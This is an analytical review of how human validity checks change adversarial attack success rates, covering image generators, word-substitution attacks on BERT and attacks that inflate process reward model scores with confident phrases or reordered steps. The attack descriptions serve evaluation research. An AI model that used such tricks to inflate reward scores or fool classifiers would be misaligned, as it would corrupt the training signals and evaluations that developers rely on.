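Transfer rates also depend on whether the denominator includes images that failed to fool the network originally attacked. Fazlija and colleagues tested only the images that had fooled it on other networks. Those networks classified at least 98.6% of the original photographs correctly, so clean errors were not a problem. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 73% of the ACA attack's images and 34% of NCF's, so ACA seems to transfer about twice as well.

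ACA fooled the victim, a specially hardened ResNet-50, on only 42.8% of the photographs, while NCF fooled it on 92.2%. Of all 2,966 attempts, ACA fooled both the victim and an ordinary ResNet-50 on 31%, and NCF did so on 32%. ACA's successes are more likely to transfer, but an attacker who starts with a fixed set of photographs would do about equally well with either. The true totals for the ordinary ResNet-50 may be higher, since some images that failed against the victim might have fooled it.

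Collins and colleagues report that NatADiff's images transfer far better than those of rival attacks, even to networks trained to resist adversarial examples. They attribute this to the features of the wrong class that NatADiff adds, which should mislead any classifier. They also note that NatADiff is free to generate any image that fools the classifier it was built on. The attacks that transferred worst were those that slightly alter a photograph. Their explanation may be right, but this freedom also allows NatADiff to produce invalid images, which would transfer just as well and get past the same defenses. Showing people a few hundred of the images that fooled all nine test classifiers would help distinguish the two explanations.

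## Fooling rates before and after a validity check

Researchers can apply a validity check after an attack, by discarding the successes that people reject, or build it into the search, so that the attack only tries changes that pass.

Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 800 of 1,000 images, and people reject 200 of the 800 altered images as invalid. Filtering those out afterward lowers the fooling rate from 80% to 60%. An attack that avoided invalid changes from the start might find valid ones for some of those 200 images, so its rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. But a check built into the attack usually has to be automatic, and if it is stricter than people are, the rate can fall far below 60%.

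### Text attacks with stricter limits

Attacks on text classifiers often replace a few words with near-synonyms. If the classifier labels movie reviews as positive or negative, the attacker wants a replacement that changes the classifier's label without changing how a person would label the review.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined one such attack, TextFooler. People rated whether its changes preserved the meaning of a passage, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average rating was 3.28, below the minimum of 4 that the paper had set for a valid attack.

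They then built a stricter version with the same search method. It raises the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a similarity of 0.98 between the whole passages, and rejects any change that adds a grammatical error. They chose the two similarity limits after studies with people. Both versions attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, on three sets of reviews and two sets of sentence pairs (SNLI and MNLI), where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. They also removed each new check in turn:

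| Dataset | TextFooler | All stricter checks | Without the word check | Without the sentence check | Without the grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

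The success rate fell by at least 71 points on every dataset. Most of the drop comes from the limit on word similarity, and the grammar check accounts for less than two points. People's average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4 on all three sets of reviews.

This result doesn't mean that 71% or more of TextFooler's examples were invalid. Morris and colleagues reran the attack instead of filtering its output, and requiring a word similarity of 0.9 presumably rules out many replacements that readers would accept.

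The experiment also corrected a published ranking of TextFooler above an older attack, GeneticAttack. The TextFooler paper had reported higher success rates for TextFooler, but TextFooler had also been allowed to use less similar words. Under identical limits on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

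### Asking readers for the label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-replacement attacks on review classifiers and kept only the texts that fooled them, so the fooling rate before the validity check was 100%. They then mixed a sample of these texts with unaltered ones and asked 378 people to label the texts as positive or negative and to say whether a computer had altered them.

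| Attack | People give the original label | People suspect an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The unaltered texts are a useful control, because people mislabeled 11.2% of them too. Not every disagreement about an altered text is therefore the attack's doing. If the attacks clearly reversed the meaning of some texts and left the rest alone, and people's error rate stayed the same, the share that kept its label would be

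(71.9 − 11.2) / (88.8 − 11.2) = 78%

But an attack can also leave a text so muddled that people guess. With two possible labels, they would then be right half the time, and the share of texts that stayed clear would be

(71.9 − 50) / (88.8 − 50) = 56%

The questionnaire had no "can't tell" option for the label, so these two cases are hard to separate.

BAE and CLARE do worst. Both use a language model to suggest words that fit a gap in the sentence, and "terrible" fits almost anywhere that "wonderful" does. TextFooler instead picks words from a list of neighbors designed to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. BAE's texts also aroused less suspicion than most, so a text can read naturally even when it no longer fits its original label.

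Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of altered words and the share of texts that kept their label, presumably because changing one word can reverse a review's sentiment.

The result for TextFooler seems to conflict with the drop of at least 71 points in the earlier study. Multiplying its 86.6% success rate on Rotten Tomatoes by the 85.9% of texts that kept their label gives a strict rate of roughly 74%, not 10.6%. The estimate is rough because the two studies attacked different classifiers, but much of the gap probably comes from what each study checked. TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which changes the meaning but perhaps not the verdict on the movie. For a classifier of reviews, the strict rule only requires the verdict to stay the same, so the check by Morris and colleagues requires considerably more.

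#### When the check itself fails

An automatic check can also be too lenient. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example of an attack that changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer about whether the sentence follows from another one. The similarity model wrongly accepts the change, so the attack counts as a success even though the classifier made no mistake.

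Morris tested how easily this happens by replacing at least three words with their opposites and checking whether two similarity models detected the change. Attacks on the classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as these attacks on the similarity models. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't measure what share of ordinary successful attacks are invalid, because ordinary attacks aren't designed to reverse the meaning.

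### A check that most attacks passed

BERT and its contemporaries are now outdated, and so are these fooling rates. More recently, *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, June 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a written solution to a math problem. Developers use the scores to train other models to reason.

The attacks are meant to raise the score without changing whether the solution is correct. They restate earlier steps, reorder independent steps, or insert phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". One measure of success is whether the score rises by more than 10%.

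Three graduate researchers checked 500 altered solutions without knowing which attack had produced them. They judged whether the final answer was the same and whether the reasoning still held together:

| Attack | Answer unchanged | Reasoning still valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating steps | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordering steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

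Reordering made solutions invalid most often because the software sometimes failed to detect that one step depended on another. The attacks otherwise don't change the mathematics, which is probably why so few solutions became invalid.

Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions and some their software couldn't read, which left 4,687 of the original 5,000. They report success rates only for this smaller set, so there is no published rate from before the check. They also probably didn't remove every invalid solution. If the 500 solutions the annotators checked were divided equally among the three attacks, the annotators would have rejected only about 27, and the rest of the 313 removals must have had other causes.

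Even so, we can limit how much invalid examples could have inflated these rates. Reordering raised the score of 32.8% of solutions for the most affected model, Math-Shepherd. If all the invalid reorderings were still in the set and each counted as a success, the strict rate would be 32.8 − 11.3 = 21.5%. Restating steps worked on 47.6% of solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and the same worst case gives 44.0%, so both attacks would still be effective.

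### Tools that generate test images

For images, the largest differences come from software testing. Riccio and Tonella collected 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 from each of five tools, for handwritten digits and again for house numbers. For pizza, they collected 20 images from each of four tools. Two people labeled every image. The assumed-label rate is 100% throughout, because the tools return only images that the classifier gets wrong. The table gives the share in which people still saw the intended class, with an image counted as a failure if the two people disagreed about whether it was recognizable:

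| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten 5 | House number 5 | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Adds noise to the pixels | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| DeepXplore | Adds patches or changes the brightness | 69% | 41% | 85% |
| DeepJanus | Redraws the outline of the digit | 89% | 4% | not tested |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters values inside a generator | 50% | 28% | 100% |
| Sinvad | Alters the vector that a generator starts from | 56% | 6% | 25% |

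The fooling rate after a validity check depends on the kind of check. Both automatic checkers accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house-number images, so they would have left the rate at 100%. People agreed that 67 of the images showed a digit, but only six showed a 5.

The 35% for DLFuzz is surprising, since the tool adds only slight noise at each step. Riccio and Tonella note that tools of this type don't limit the total change, so small steps can add up. The house-number images are also blurry and sometimes include part of a neighboring digit. Nobody labeled unaltered images for comparison, so some of the apparent loss may not come from the attacks.

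Maryam and colleagues later extended this work to diffusion models. Besides the digits, teddy bears and pizza described earlier, they tested CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. With the larger step size, all three kinds of generator had an assumed-label rate of 100%. After people checked the images, the strict rate was 43% for the diffusion model (37 of 87 attempts), 10% for the VAE (4 of 39) and 7% for the GAN (5 of 69). The paper says the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as the GAN here, but by these counts it produced about seven times as many.

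Some tools produce too many images for people to label them all. *DiffGAN* (2024) had experts label a sample of images as valid or invalid, then resampled those labels 1,000 times to estimate the valid share of the whole set. Resampling shows how much the estimate depends on which images were in the sample, but it can't correct any labeling mistakes.

### Label changes inside a pixel limit

Attacks that keep every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value need a validity check when that distance is large, although they are assumed not to. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray.

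For an image x of class y, Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives it another recognizable class:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which o(x + Δ) is a class other than y

Some allowed change can turn the image into a different class when the limit ε is above ε*(x), but none can when ε is below it. However, ε*(x) varies from image to image. Covering a small bird in a large photograph may take only a few pixels, while covering a pizza that fills the picture would take far more.

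Finding a distance measure that never fails is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, two images of the same class would always be closer to each other than to any image of another class. Anyone who had it could classify every image perfectly with one labeled example per class, by giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

#### A check that raises the error rate

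Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 cannot alter its correct answer. They ran it on the 100 digits they had altered automatically within that limit, and on 50 that one of them had altered by hand.

On the automatically altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, so the assumed-label fooling rate was 4%. But it agreed with people's new labels 63% of the time, an error rate of 37%. On the digits altered by hand, the error rate was 88%.

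Here the check makes the classifier look worse, because the errors are images where f(x) = y but people no longer see y. The strict rate can't exceed 4%, since it counts only images that still show y. The loose rule counts the errors on images that no longer show y. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but the answer it guarantees is wrong for some images.

Training a classifier to ignore pixel changes seems to make this problem worse. Among the digits whose label had changed at a limit of 0.4, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 51%, while five classifiers hardened against various small changes agreed on 8% to 27%.

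*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an image changes greatly but the classifier's answer stays the same. It notes that researchers have not yet used existing methods for measuring human perception in this setting.

#### The standard limit for small photographs

A limit of 0.4 is much larger than most researchers use for color photographs. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03.

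In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a classifier that got 74% of CIFAR-10 images right under a strong attack within this limit, a record at the time. They then had a small number of people label attacked images that had fooled it. From these labels, they estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label.

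If the classifier got all of the invalid 10% wrong, those images would make up 38% of its apparent errors. Its error rate would fall from 26% to 16% if invalid images count as failed attacks, or to about 18% (16/90) if they are excluded.

This also limits the score any classifier can reach. One that always agreed with people would score about 90% on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues separately predicted from their training runs that scores would level off near 90%, however much computing power developers used. The two figures are strikingly close, though this may be partly a coincidence.

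The 10% figure shouldn't be applied to every attack within 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues built their images against a hardened classifier, and they cite earlier work in which such images misled people more often than images built against ordinary classifiers. An attack on a hardened classifier has to alter something closer to what people use to recognize an image, while an ordinary classifier may change its answer because of faint noise that means nothing to people.

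#### Work since 2025

Later studies support this concern but give few figures. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image. Both the classifier and most people took an altered image of a house for a road, and one of the sea for a mountain. The paper reports that such changes were fairly common among the successful attacks, but gives no percentage.

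In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people rarely noticed the smallest changes but often noticed those at 8/255. People can notice a change without seeing a different class, so most of those images may still have kept their labels.

An obvious change to an image can leave its label correct. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays geometric patterns over photographs. Six people named the object correctly more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, so a label check would remove at most about 7% of these images. The photographs came from ten easily distinguished classes, so people might do worse with all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

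In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared 17 hardened ImageNet classifiers with people on 1,008 test images that other classifiers had helped to produce. The classifiers agreed with people on 61% to 73% of the images. Because people also disagree with each other, the estimated ceiling was 86% to 88%. The classifiers that best resisted pixel attacks didn't agree with people more often. A good score against the original labels is therefore weak evidence that a classifier categorizes images as people do.

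### Which attacks lose most

A validity check lowers fooling rates most for methods that search through a generator's inputs, especially on digits. Only about 5% of the misclassified house numbers from Sinvad and the diffusion model still showed the intended class. Other generated images passed more often. People confirmed the labels of nearly nine-tenths of Song and colleagues' handwritten digits, while Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged nearly half of SD-NAE's images invalid.

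After a validity check, the fooling rates of word-replacement attacks drop sharply for BAE and CLARE but barely change for IGA. The rates drop least for restated solutions, geometric patterns and faint noise against ordinary classifiers, because these changes mostly preserve whatever determines the label.

Whether an altered input keeps its true label depends on the classes as well as the attack. A few strokes can turn a 5 into a 6, and one word can turn praise into criticism, but turning a pizza into something else takes a much larger change. All five testing tools kept the label less often on house numbers than on handwritten digits, and the four that were also tested on pizza images kept it more often there than on house numbers.

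A validity check can also remove more images when the classifier is better. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier study, in which test images were more likely to be invalid when the tool generated them against a good classifier than a poor one. If a classifier makes few real mistakes, a search that continues until the classifier's answer changes is more likely to end with an image whose true class has changed. A validity rate measured on an old classifier may therefore be too high for a newer one, even with the same attack.

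## Which published rates can be compared

Lin and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 43.5% for their SD-NAE attack, and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues got 55.15% when they reran it. The gaps are much larger for other attacks. Chen, Gao and colleagues reported 99.1% for AdvDiffuser, but Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' rebuilt version reached only 31.38%. Song and colleagues' attack scored above 84% on digits and faces, but 14.0% when Lin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet classes.

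The table below shows how each rate was obtained. It includes Collins and colleagues' NatADiff attack, which mixes two classes, and SD-MIAE, which extends SD-NAE and is described by Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*. All the images are generated from scratch.

| Attack, and who ran it | Images | Victim | Counting rule | Who judged the images | Start | One attempt | Rate |
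|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song's, by Song and colleagues | Digits | Two certified classifiers | Share of fooling images that show y | Five crowd workers | Random vector | One image, after unlimited restarts | 86.6%, 88.8% |
| Song's, by Chen and colleagues | Faces | Hardened gender classifier | Assumed-label | No check described | Random vector | One image | 91.1% |
| Song's, by Lin and colleagues | Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Strict | The researchers | Correctly classified image | One run | 14.0% |
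| SD-NAE, by Lin and colleagues | Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Strict | The researchers | Correctly classified image | A run of 20 images | 43.5% |
| SD-NAE, by Haque and colleagues | Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Strict, according to the text | Someone, by hand | Correctly classified image | A run of 25 steps | 44% |
| SD-NAE, by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | 466 ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Assumed-label | Nobody | Random noise, 28% clean error | One image | 55.15% |
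| SD-NAE, by Hu and colleagues | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Average of six networks | Relative | The classifier, on a harmless twin | Twin classified correctly | One pair | 47.4% |
| AdvDiffuser, by Chen and colleagues | Faces | Hardened gender classifier | Assumed-label | No check described | Random noise | One image | 99.1% |
| AdvDiffuser, by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | 466 ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Assumed-label | Nobody | Random noise, 28% clean error | One image | 31.38% |
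| VENOM, by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | 466 ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Assumed-label | Nobody | Random noise, 28% clean error | One image, after repeated rounds | 99.18% |
| SD-MIAE, by Haque and colleagues | Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Strict, according to the text | Someone, by hand | Correctly classified image | A run of 25 steps plus pixel changes | 79% |
| NatADiff, by Collins and colleagues | ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | Assumed-label | 22 people, on a small sample only | Random noise | One image, after up to five passes | 96.9%, 99.3% |

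### Where the gaps come from

The gap between the 86.6% and 14.0% success rates for Song and colleagues' attack could come entirely from their different denominators. The 86.6% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier, while the 14.0% is a share of all attempts (28 successes in 200 runs). Suppose the attack fooled the classifier in 32 of those runs and the judges accepted 28 of the resulting images. Dividing 28 by all 200 runs gives 14.0%, while dividing by the 32 gives 87.5%, close to the reported 86.6%.

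The real experiment was probably not this simple. Lin and colleagues write that some runs ended in nonsensical images, so the judges may have rejected more than four. BigGAN also generated complex photographs instead of single digits, so the data and generator surely account for some of the difference.

For AdvDiffuser, the definition does not explain any difference in success rates, because both groups counted any image with f(x) ≠ y. But the 99.1% rate comes from face images and a two-class classifier. Chen and colleagues show ImageNet images generated from scratch but report no success rate for them.

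Their other near-perfect results are for edited photographs. Three hardened ImageNet networks classified only 0.2% to 0.6% of 1,000 such images correctly. For CIFAR-10, a table of "attack success rates" lists values between 0.27% and 11.77%, which make sense only as the classifiers' accuracy after the attack. The success rates would then be about 88% to 90% on three hardened classifiers and 99.7% on an ordinary one.

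On ImageNet, the original attack took up to 25 small steps at each of 400 denoising steps, using a generator that works directly on pixels. The rebuilt version used a different generator, different settings and harder data, which probably explains the 31.38%.

SD-NAE mixes the two cases. If every clean error persisted, removing them would cut the rerun's 55.15% to about 38%. If half of the remaining successes were invalid, the strict rate would be about 19%. Although the rerun's published rate is higher than the original experiment's 43.5%, it would probably have been lower under the original rule. Two advantages of the original experiment could explain this. It used ten handpicked classes, and it counted a success if any of 20 images worked.

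#### The same images under two counts

Hu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they report two rates for the same images. One is the classifiers' accuracy, which gives the assumed-label rate when subtracted from 100%. The other is their relative rate, which includes only pairs whose harmless twin the classifier gets right. These are the results for attacks built on ResNet-50, averaged over six networks:

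| Classes and count | SD-NAE | VENOM |
|---|---|---|
| Original classes, assumed-label rate | 62.9% | 65.5% |
| Original classes, relative rate | 47.4% | 34.4% |
| Broader classes, assumed-label rate | 41.4% | 49.0% |
| Broader classes, relative rate | 31.8% | 34.9% |

With the original classes, SD-NAE leads by 13 points under the relative rate, which leaves out pairs whose twin is also misclassified, and VENOM leads under the other count. VENOM's images look almost the same as their twins, so a classifier that misclassifies the twin usually misclassifies the attacked image too. If this always happened, VENOM's two rates would imply that the networks misclassified about 47% of the twins. SD-NAE's images look quite different from their twins, so the relative rate removes less of its class drift. VENOM leads again with broader classes, though the prompts also changed.

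#### The same count with different settings

Fooling rates can differ even when two papers use the same definition. Collins and colleagues and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues both ran DiffAttack, which edits existing photographs, on the same public set of ImageNet-style images. Both attacked a ResNet-50 and counted any misclassification. Their rates on that network were similar, at 92.5% and 94.3%, but when they tried the edited images on Inception-v3, the rates were 47.1% and 70.8%.

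Class drift and clean error probably did not cause that 24-point gap, since the attack changes the photographs only slightly and Inception-v3 misclassified only 7.6% of the originals in the first experiment. The attack settings or the particular trained networks must have differed. A 20-point gap between two papers' transfer rates is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

Rebuilding an attack can change its measured rate even more. In tests by Dai and colleagues and by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, AdvDiff fooled the network it attacked on about 99% of images. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Hu and colleagues, its relative rate averaged 4.9% over six networks. If that average includes ResNet-50, as it appears to, the rate on ResNet-50 can't have exceeded 6 × 4.9%, or about 29%. No reasonable change of counting rule would reduce 99% to 29% for images that barely differ from their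 twins, so the version Hu and colleagues tested must have been much weaker.

### SD-MIAE and its 35-point gain

SD-MIAE has two stages. The first adjusts the encoding of the class word, as SD-NAE does. The second changes the pixels of the finished image, each by at most ε. At every step, it calculates the direction g that most increases the classifier's error and adds it to a running total m, called the momentum:

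m ← μm + g / ‖g‖₁

x ← x + (ε/T) sign(m)

T is the number of steps, and μ sets how much weight earlier directions keep. Haque and colleagues chose μ = 1, so every earlier direction keeps its full weight.

Haque and colleagues made 100 attempts, ten for each of ten classes. The misclassification rate was 4% without an attack, 44% for SD-NAE and 79% for SD-MIAE. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 54% for SD-NAE and 70% to 86% for SD-MIAE, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper does not mention using separate images to choose ε and μ, so the 79% may be slightly too high.

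The more important problem is that the entire 35-point gain comes from changing pixels, which SD-NAE isn't allowed to do. With ε set to zero, the second stage does nothing and the rate is 44%. An ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no resistance to pixel changes. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, two standard pixel attacks fooled one on 99.4% and 100% of photographs. A fairer comparison would apply the second stage to unattacked generated images. If that also gave 79%, adjusting the class word would contribute nothing to that rate.

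The size of the pixel changes is also unclear. The algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and on that scale the chosen ε of 0.2 is more than six times the usual limit of 8/255. But the tests went up to ε = 2.0, twice the full range of that scale, so the experiment may have used different units.

#### Whether anyone checked the images

Haque and colleagues write that they counted all misclassified images and then manually verified that these still resembled the original class, which is the strict rule. They don't say who checked the images, how many people took part or how many images they rejected.

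Two details make it doubtful that every reported rate includes this check. With ε = 1.0 and full momentum, the rate is 100%, so the judges would have had to accept every image, yet the paper warns that a large ε leaves visible artifacts. It also says that SD-NAE's most confident errors were mainly on "highly distorted and unrecognizable" images, which should have failed a manual check. In other examples, SD-NAE turned a hamster into a human and a monarch butterfly into a tiger.

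The formal definition is ambiguous. It describes O(x) as the true label "assigned by the model" and F(x) as the predicted label. If "the model" is the classifier, the two labels are always equal and no image can be a natural adversarial example. If it is the generator, O(x) is the requested class and the definition becomes the assumed-label rule. The wording is probably a slip, since the description of the experiment includes a check by hand.

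It is safest to treat 79% as an upper limit on the strict rate. The 35-point gap could overstate or understate the true difference, depending on how many invalid images each total includes. The 44% for SD-NAE is close to the original 43.5%, and the two experiments used the same small generator and three of the same classes. That agreement is reassuring only if both groups judged the images the same way.

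Both attacks succeeded far less often when the target was a particular wrong class, the one just before the true class in ImageNet's list. SD-NAE never succeeded, and SD-MIAE succeeded in 7% of attempts.

### NatADiff's rates and images

NatADiff combines an ordinary prompt with one that names both classes. If v₁ and v₂ are the directions in which these prompts push the image, the combined push is

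7.5 × [(1 − μ)v₁ + μv₂]

Collins and colleagues set μ to 0.2, so the mixed prompt has a fifth of the weight. (This μ is unrelated to SD-MIAE's momentum.) The victim classifier also pushes the image towards the wrong class. If the finished image doesn't get the intended wrong label, the attack tries again with a stronger push, for a total of up to five passes.

Each row of the table is based on 2,000 images. The transfer rate is the average over the eight networks that the attack didn't use, and a lower FID means a closer match to the named collection:

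| Attacked network | Wrong class | Rate on that network | Transfer rate | FID, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Similar | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |
| Inception-v3 | Random | 97.9% | 49.8% | 66.6 | 78.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Similar | 99.4% | 63.4% | 50.5 | 98.9 |
| ViT-H | Random | 98.5% | 70.0% | 88.0 | 93.5 |
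| ViT-H | Similar | 99.6% | 66.0% | 53.9 | 96.2 |

Collins and colleagues say that artifacts inflate the fooling rate of the ViT-H attack with a random wrong class, and the attack's FID of 88.0 is consistent with this.

The NatADiff paper also argues that its images resemble real photographs that fool classifiers, because their FID against ImageNet-A is low. This holds for random targets on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. On ResNet-50, NatADiff scored 77.3 and the paper's version of AdvDiff scored 92.4. With similar targets, NatADiff scored 95.9, slightly worse than AdvDiff's 92.7. The versions with the best transfer rates on these two networks are therefore not the ones that best match ImageNet-A.

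#### A missing baseline

The paper's 5.3% clean error for ResNet-50 was measured on real photographs. NatADiff starts from random noise, so the proper baseline is the error on images that Stable Diffusion generates without an attack. Two other results suggest that this error is around 30%.

In a test of 50 images using the weakest attack setting against ViT-H, ViT-H misclassified 30% of the images, and the eight unattacked networks misclassified 24% to 34%. The attack probably had very little effect, and most of these errors would have occurred without it. AdvDiff's images hardly differ from unattacked ones, yet when ResNet-50 was the victim and targets were random, the other eight networks misclassified 31.4% on average.

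If the clean error is 31.4% and those errors persist, NatADiff's best transfer rate from ResNet-50 falls from 64.3% to 48%, which is still high. AdvDiff's rate would fall to zero, so NatADiff keeps its advantage after the correction.

#### Better scores for worse images

Collins and colleagues also varied μ. As they raised it from 0 to 0.5, the average fooling rate over all nine networks rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and the FID against ImageNet improved from 67.7 to 61.7. But at large values, some images showed both classes, and others showed only the wrong one. Choosing μ by fooling rate and FID would therefore have selected the setting that most often produced invalid test images.

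They chose 0.2 partly because they saw neither problem in the images they inspected at that setting, but a later check with 22 people found some cases. The participants looked at 60 random images from the ResNet-50 attacks, limited to 148 classes that the researchers considered easy to recognize. They reported the requested class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%.

This check makes NatADiff's rates much more informative than most, but it has some limits. Participants chose among three answers, none of which was "both", so they couldn't report that an image showed both classes. The result also combines random and similar targets, which may drift at different rates.

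### Recovering a strict rate

The strict rate is the reported rate times v, the share of the counted successes that are valid. The 91% for NatADiff can give limits on v but not its exact value, because the sample came from all the images, including any that failed to fool the classifier.

Let a be the reported assumed-label rate and u the share of all images that show the requested class. In the worst case, every invalid image is among the counted successes. In the best case, as few of them are as possible. Therefore

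max(0, a + u − 1) ≤ strict rate ≤ min(a, u)

With u = 91%, the limits for the ResNet-50 attack with similar targets are:

| Classifier | Reported rate | Lowest strict rate | Highest strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (attacked) | 99.3% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 68.3% | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| ViT-H | 45.3% | 36.3% | 45.3% |

The limits are close together for ResNet-50 because almost every image fooled it. For the other two networks, the true rate is probably near the lower limit, because drifted images transfer easily.

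The 91% also has a sampling error. If all participants saw the same 60 images and agreed about each one, the 95% confidence interval would be about 81% to 96%. The strict rate on ResNet-50 would then be between 80% and 96%. All of these figures apply only to the 148 easier classes.

This allows a cautious comparison with SD-NAE, whose strict rate on a ResNet-50 was 43.5%, with an interval of about 37% to 50%. NatADiff's starting images didn't have to be correctly classified, but that can't account for the difference. Suppose 31% of them were misclassified before the attack and all of those counted as strict successes. Even if NatADiff's strict rate were only 80%, the attack would have succeeded on 49 of the remaining 69 images in every 100, or 71%.

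NatADiff was therefore more successful as run, at least on classes that people recognize easily. But NatADiff also used a larger version of Stable Diffusion and could start over with stronger steering, so the comparison doesn't show that its steering method is better.

Without a human check, u could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the strict rate could be anything from 0 to a. For AdvDiffuser's faces, that range is 0 to 99.1%. The true rate is presumably much closer to 99.1%, but we can't establish that from the published number alone.

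### What a paper should report

Most of these problems would disappear if papers published a small table that counts images by what people see and what the classifier answers. For the batch of 100 broccoli images used earlier, it would look like this:

| People see | Classifier names the requested class | Classifier names what people see instead | Classifier names something else |
|---|---|---|---|
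| The requested class | 50 | Impossible | 30 |
| Another class | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Nothing recognizable | 0 | Impossible | 6 |

Readers can compute any of the rates from these seven counts. The loose rate, for example, is 30 + 3 + 6 = 39%. If researchers check only a random sample of the mismatches, they can estimate the last two columns and report the first column as a single total of 53. These figures are enough to compute every rate except the loose one and the one that excludes invalid images.

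To account for clean error, researchers should report how many images the classifier got wrong only before the attack, only after it, both times, and neither time. These counts show how many clean errors persisted, so nobody has to assume that all of them did.

A paper should also state the maximum number of tries and give the success rate after, say, one, five and 20 tries. Readers could then roughly compare an attack that allows five passes with one that allows 20 steps. Unattacked images should get the same number of tries.

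The description of the oracle should cover who the judges were, whether they knew the requested class, which answers they could choose and how the researchers combined the judges' votes. The judges should also label some real photographs of the same classes. If they recognize only 90% of those, the same rate on generated images is not evidence of class drift.

Every rate needs a confidence interval based on the number of independent observations. If 22 people each judge the same 60 images, their 1,320 answers aren't independent. Treating them as independent would put the margin of error on NatADiff's 91% at about 1.5 percentage points, while counting only the 60 images puts it at about 7. With only ten classes, as in the SD-NAE and SD-MIAE experiments, the interval should also allow for differences between classes, since one unusually easy or difficult class can shift the result by several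 points.
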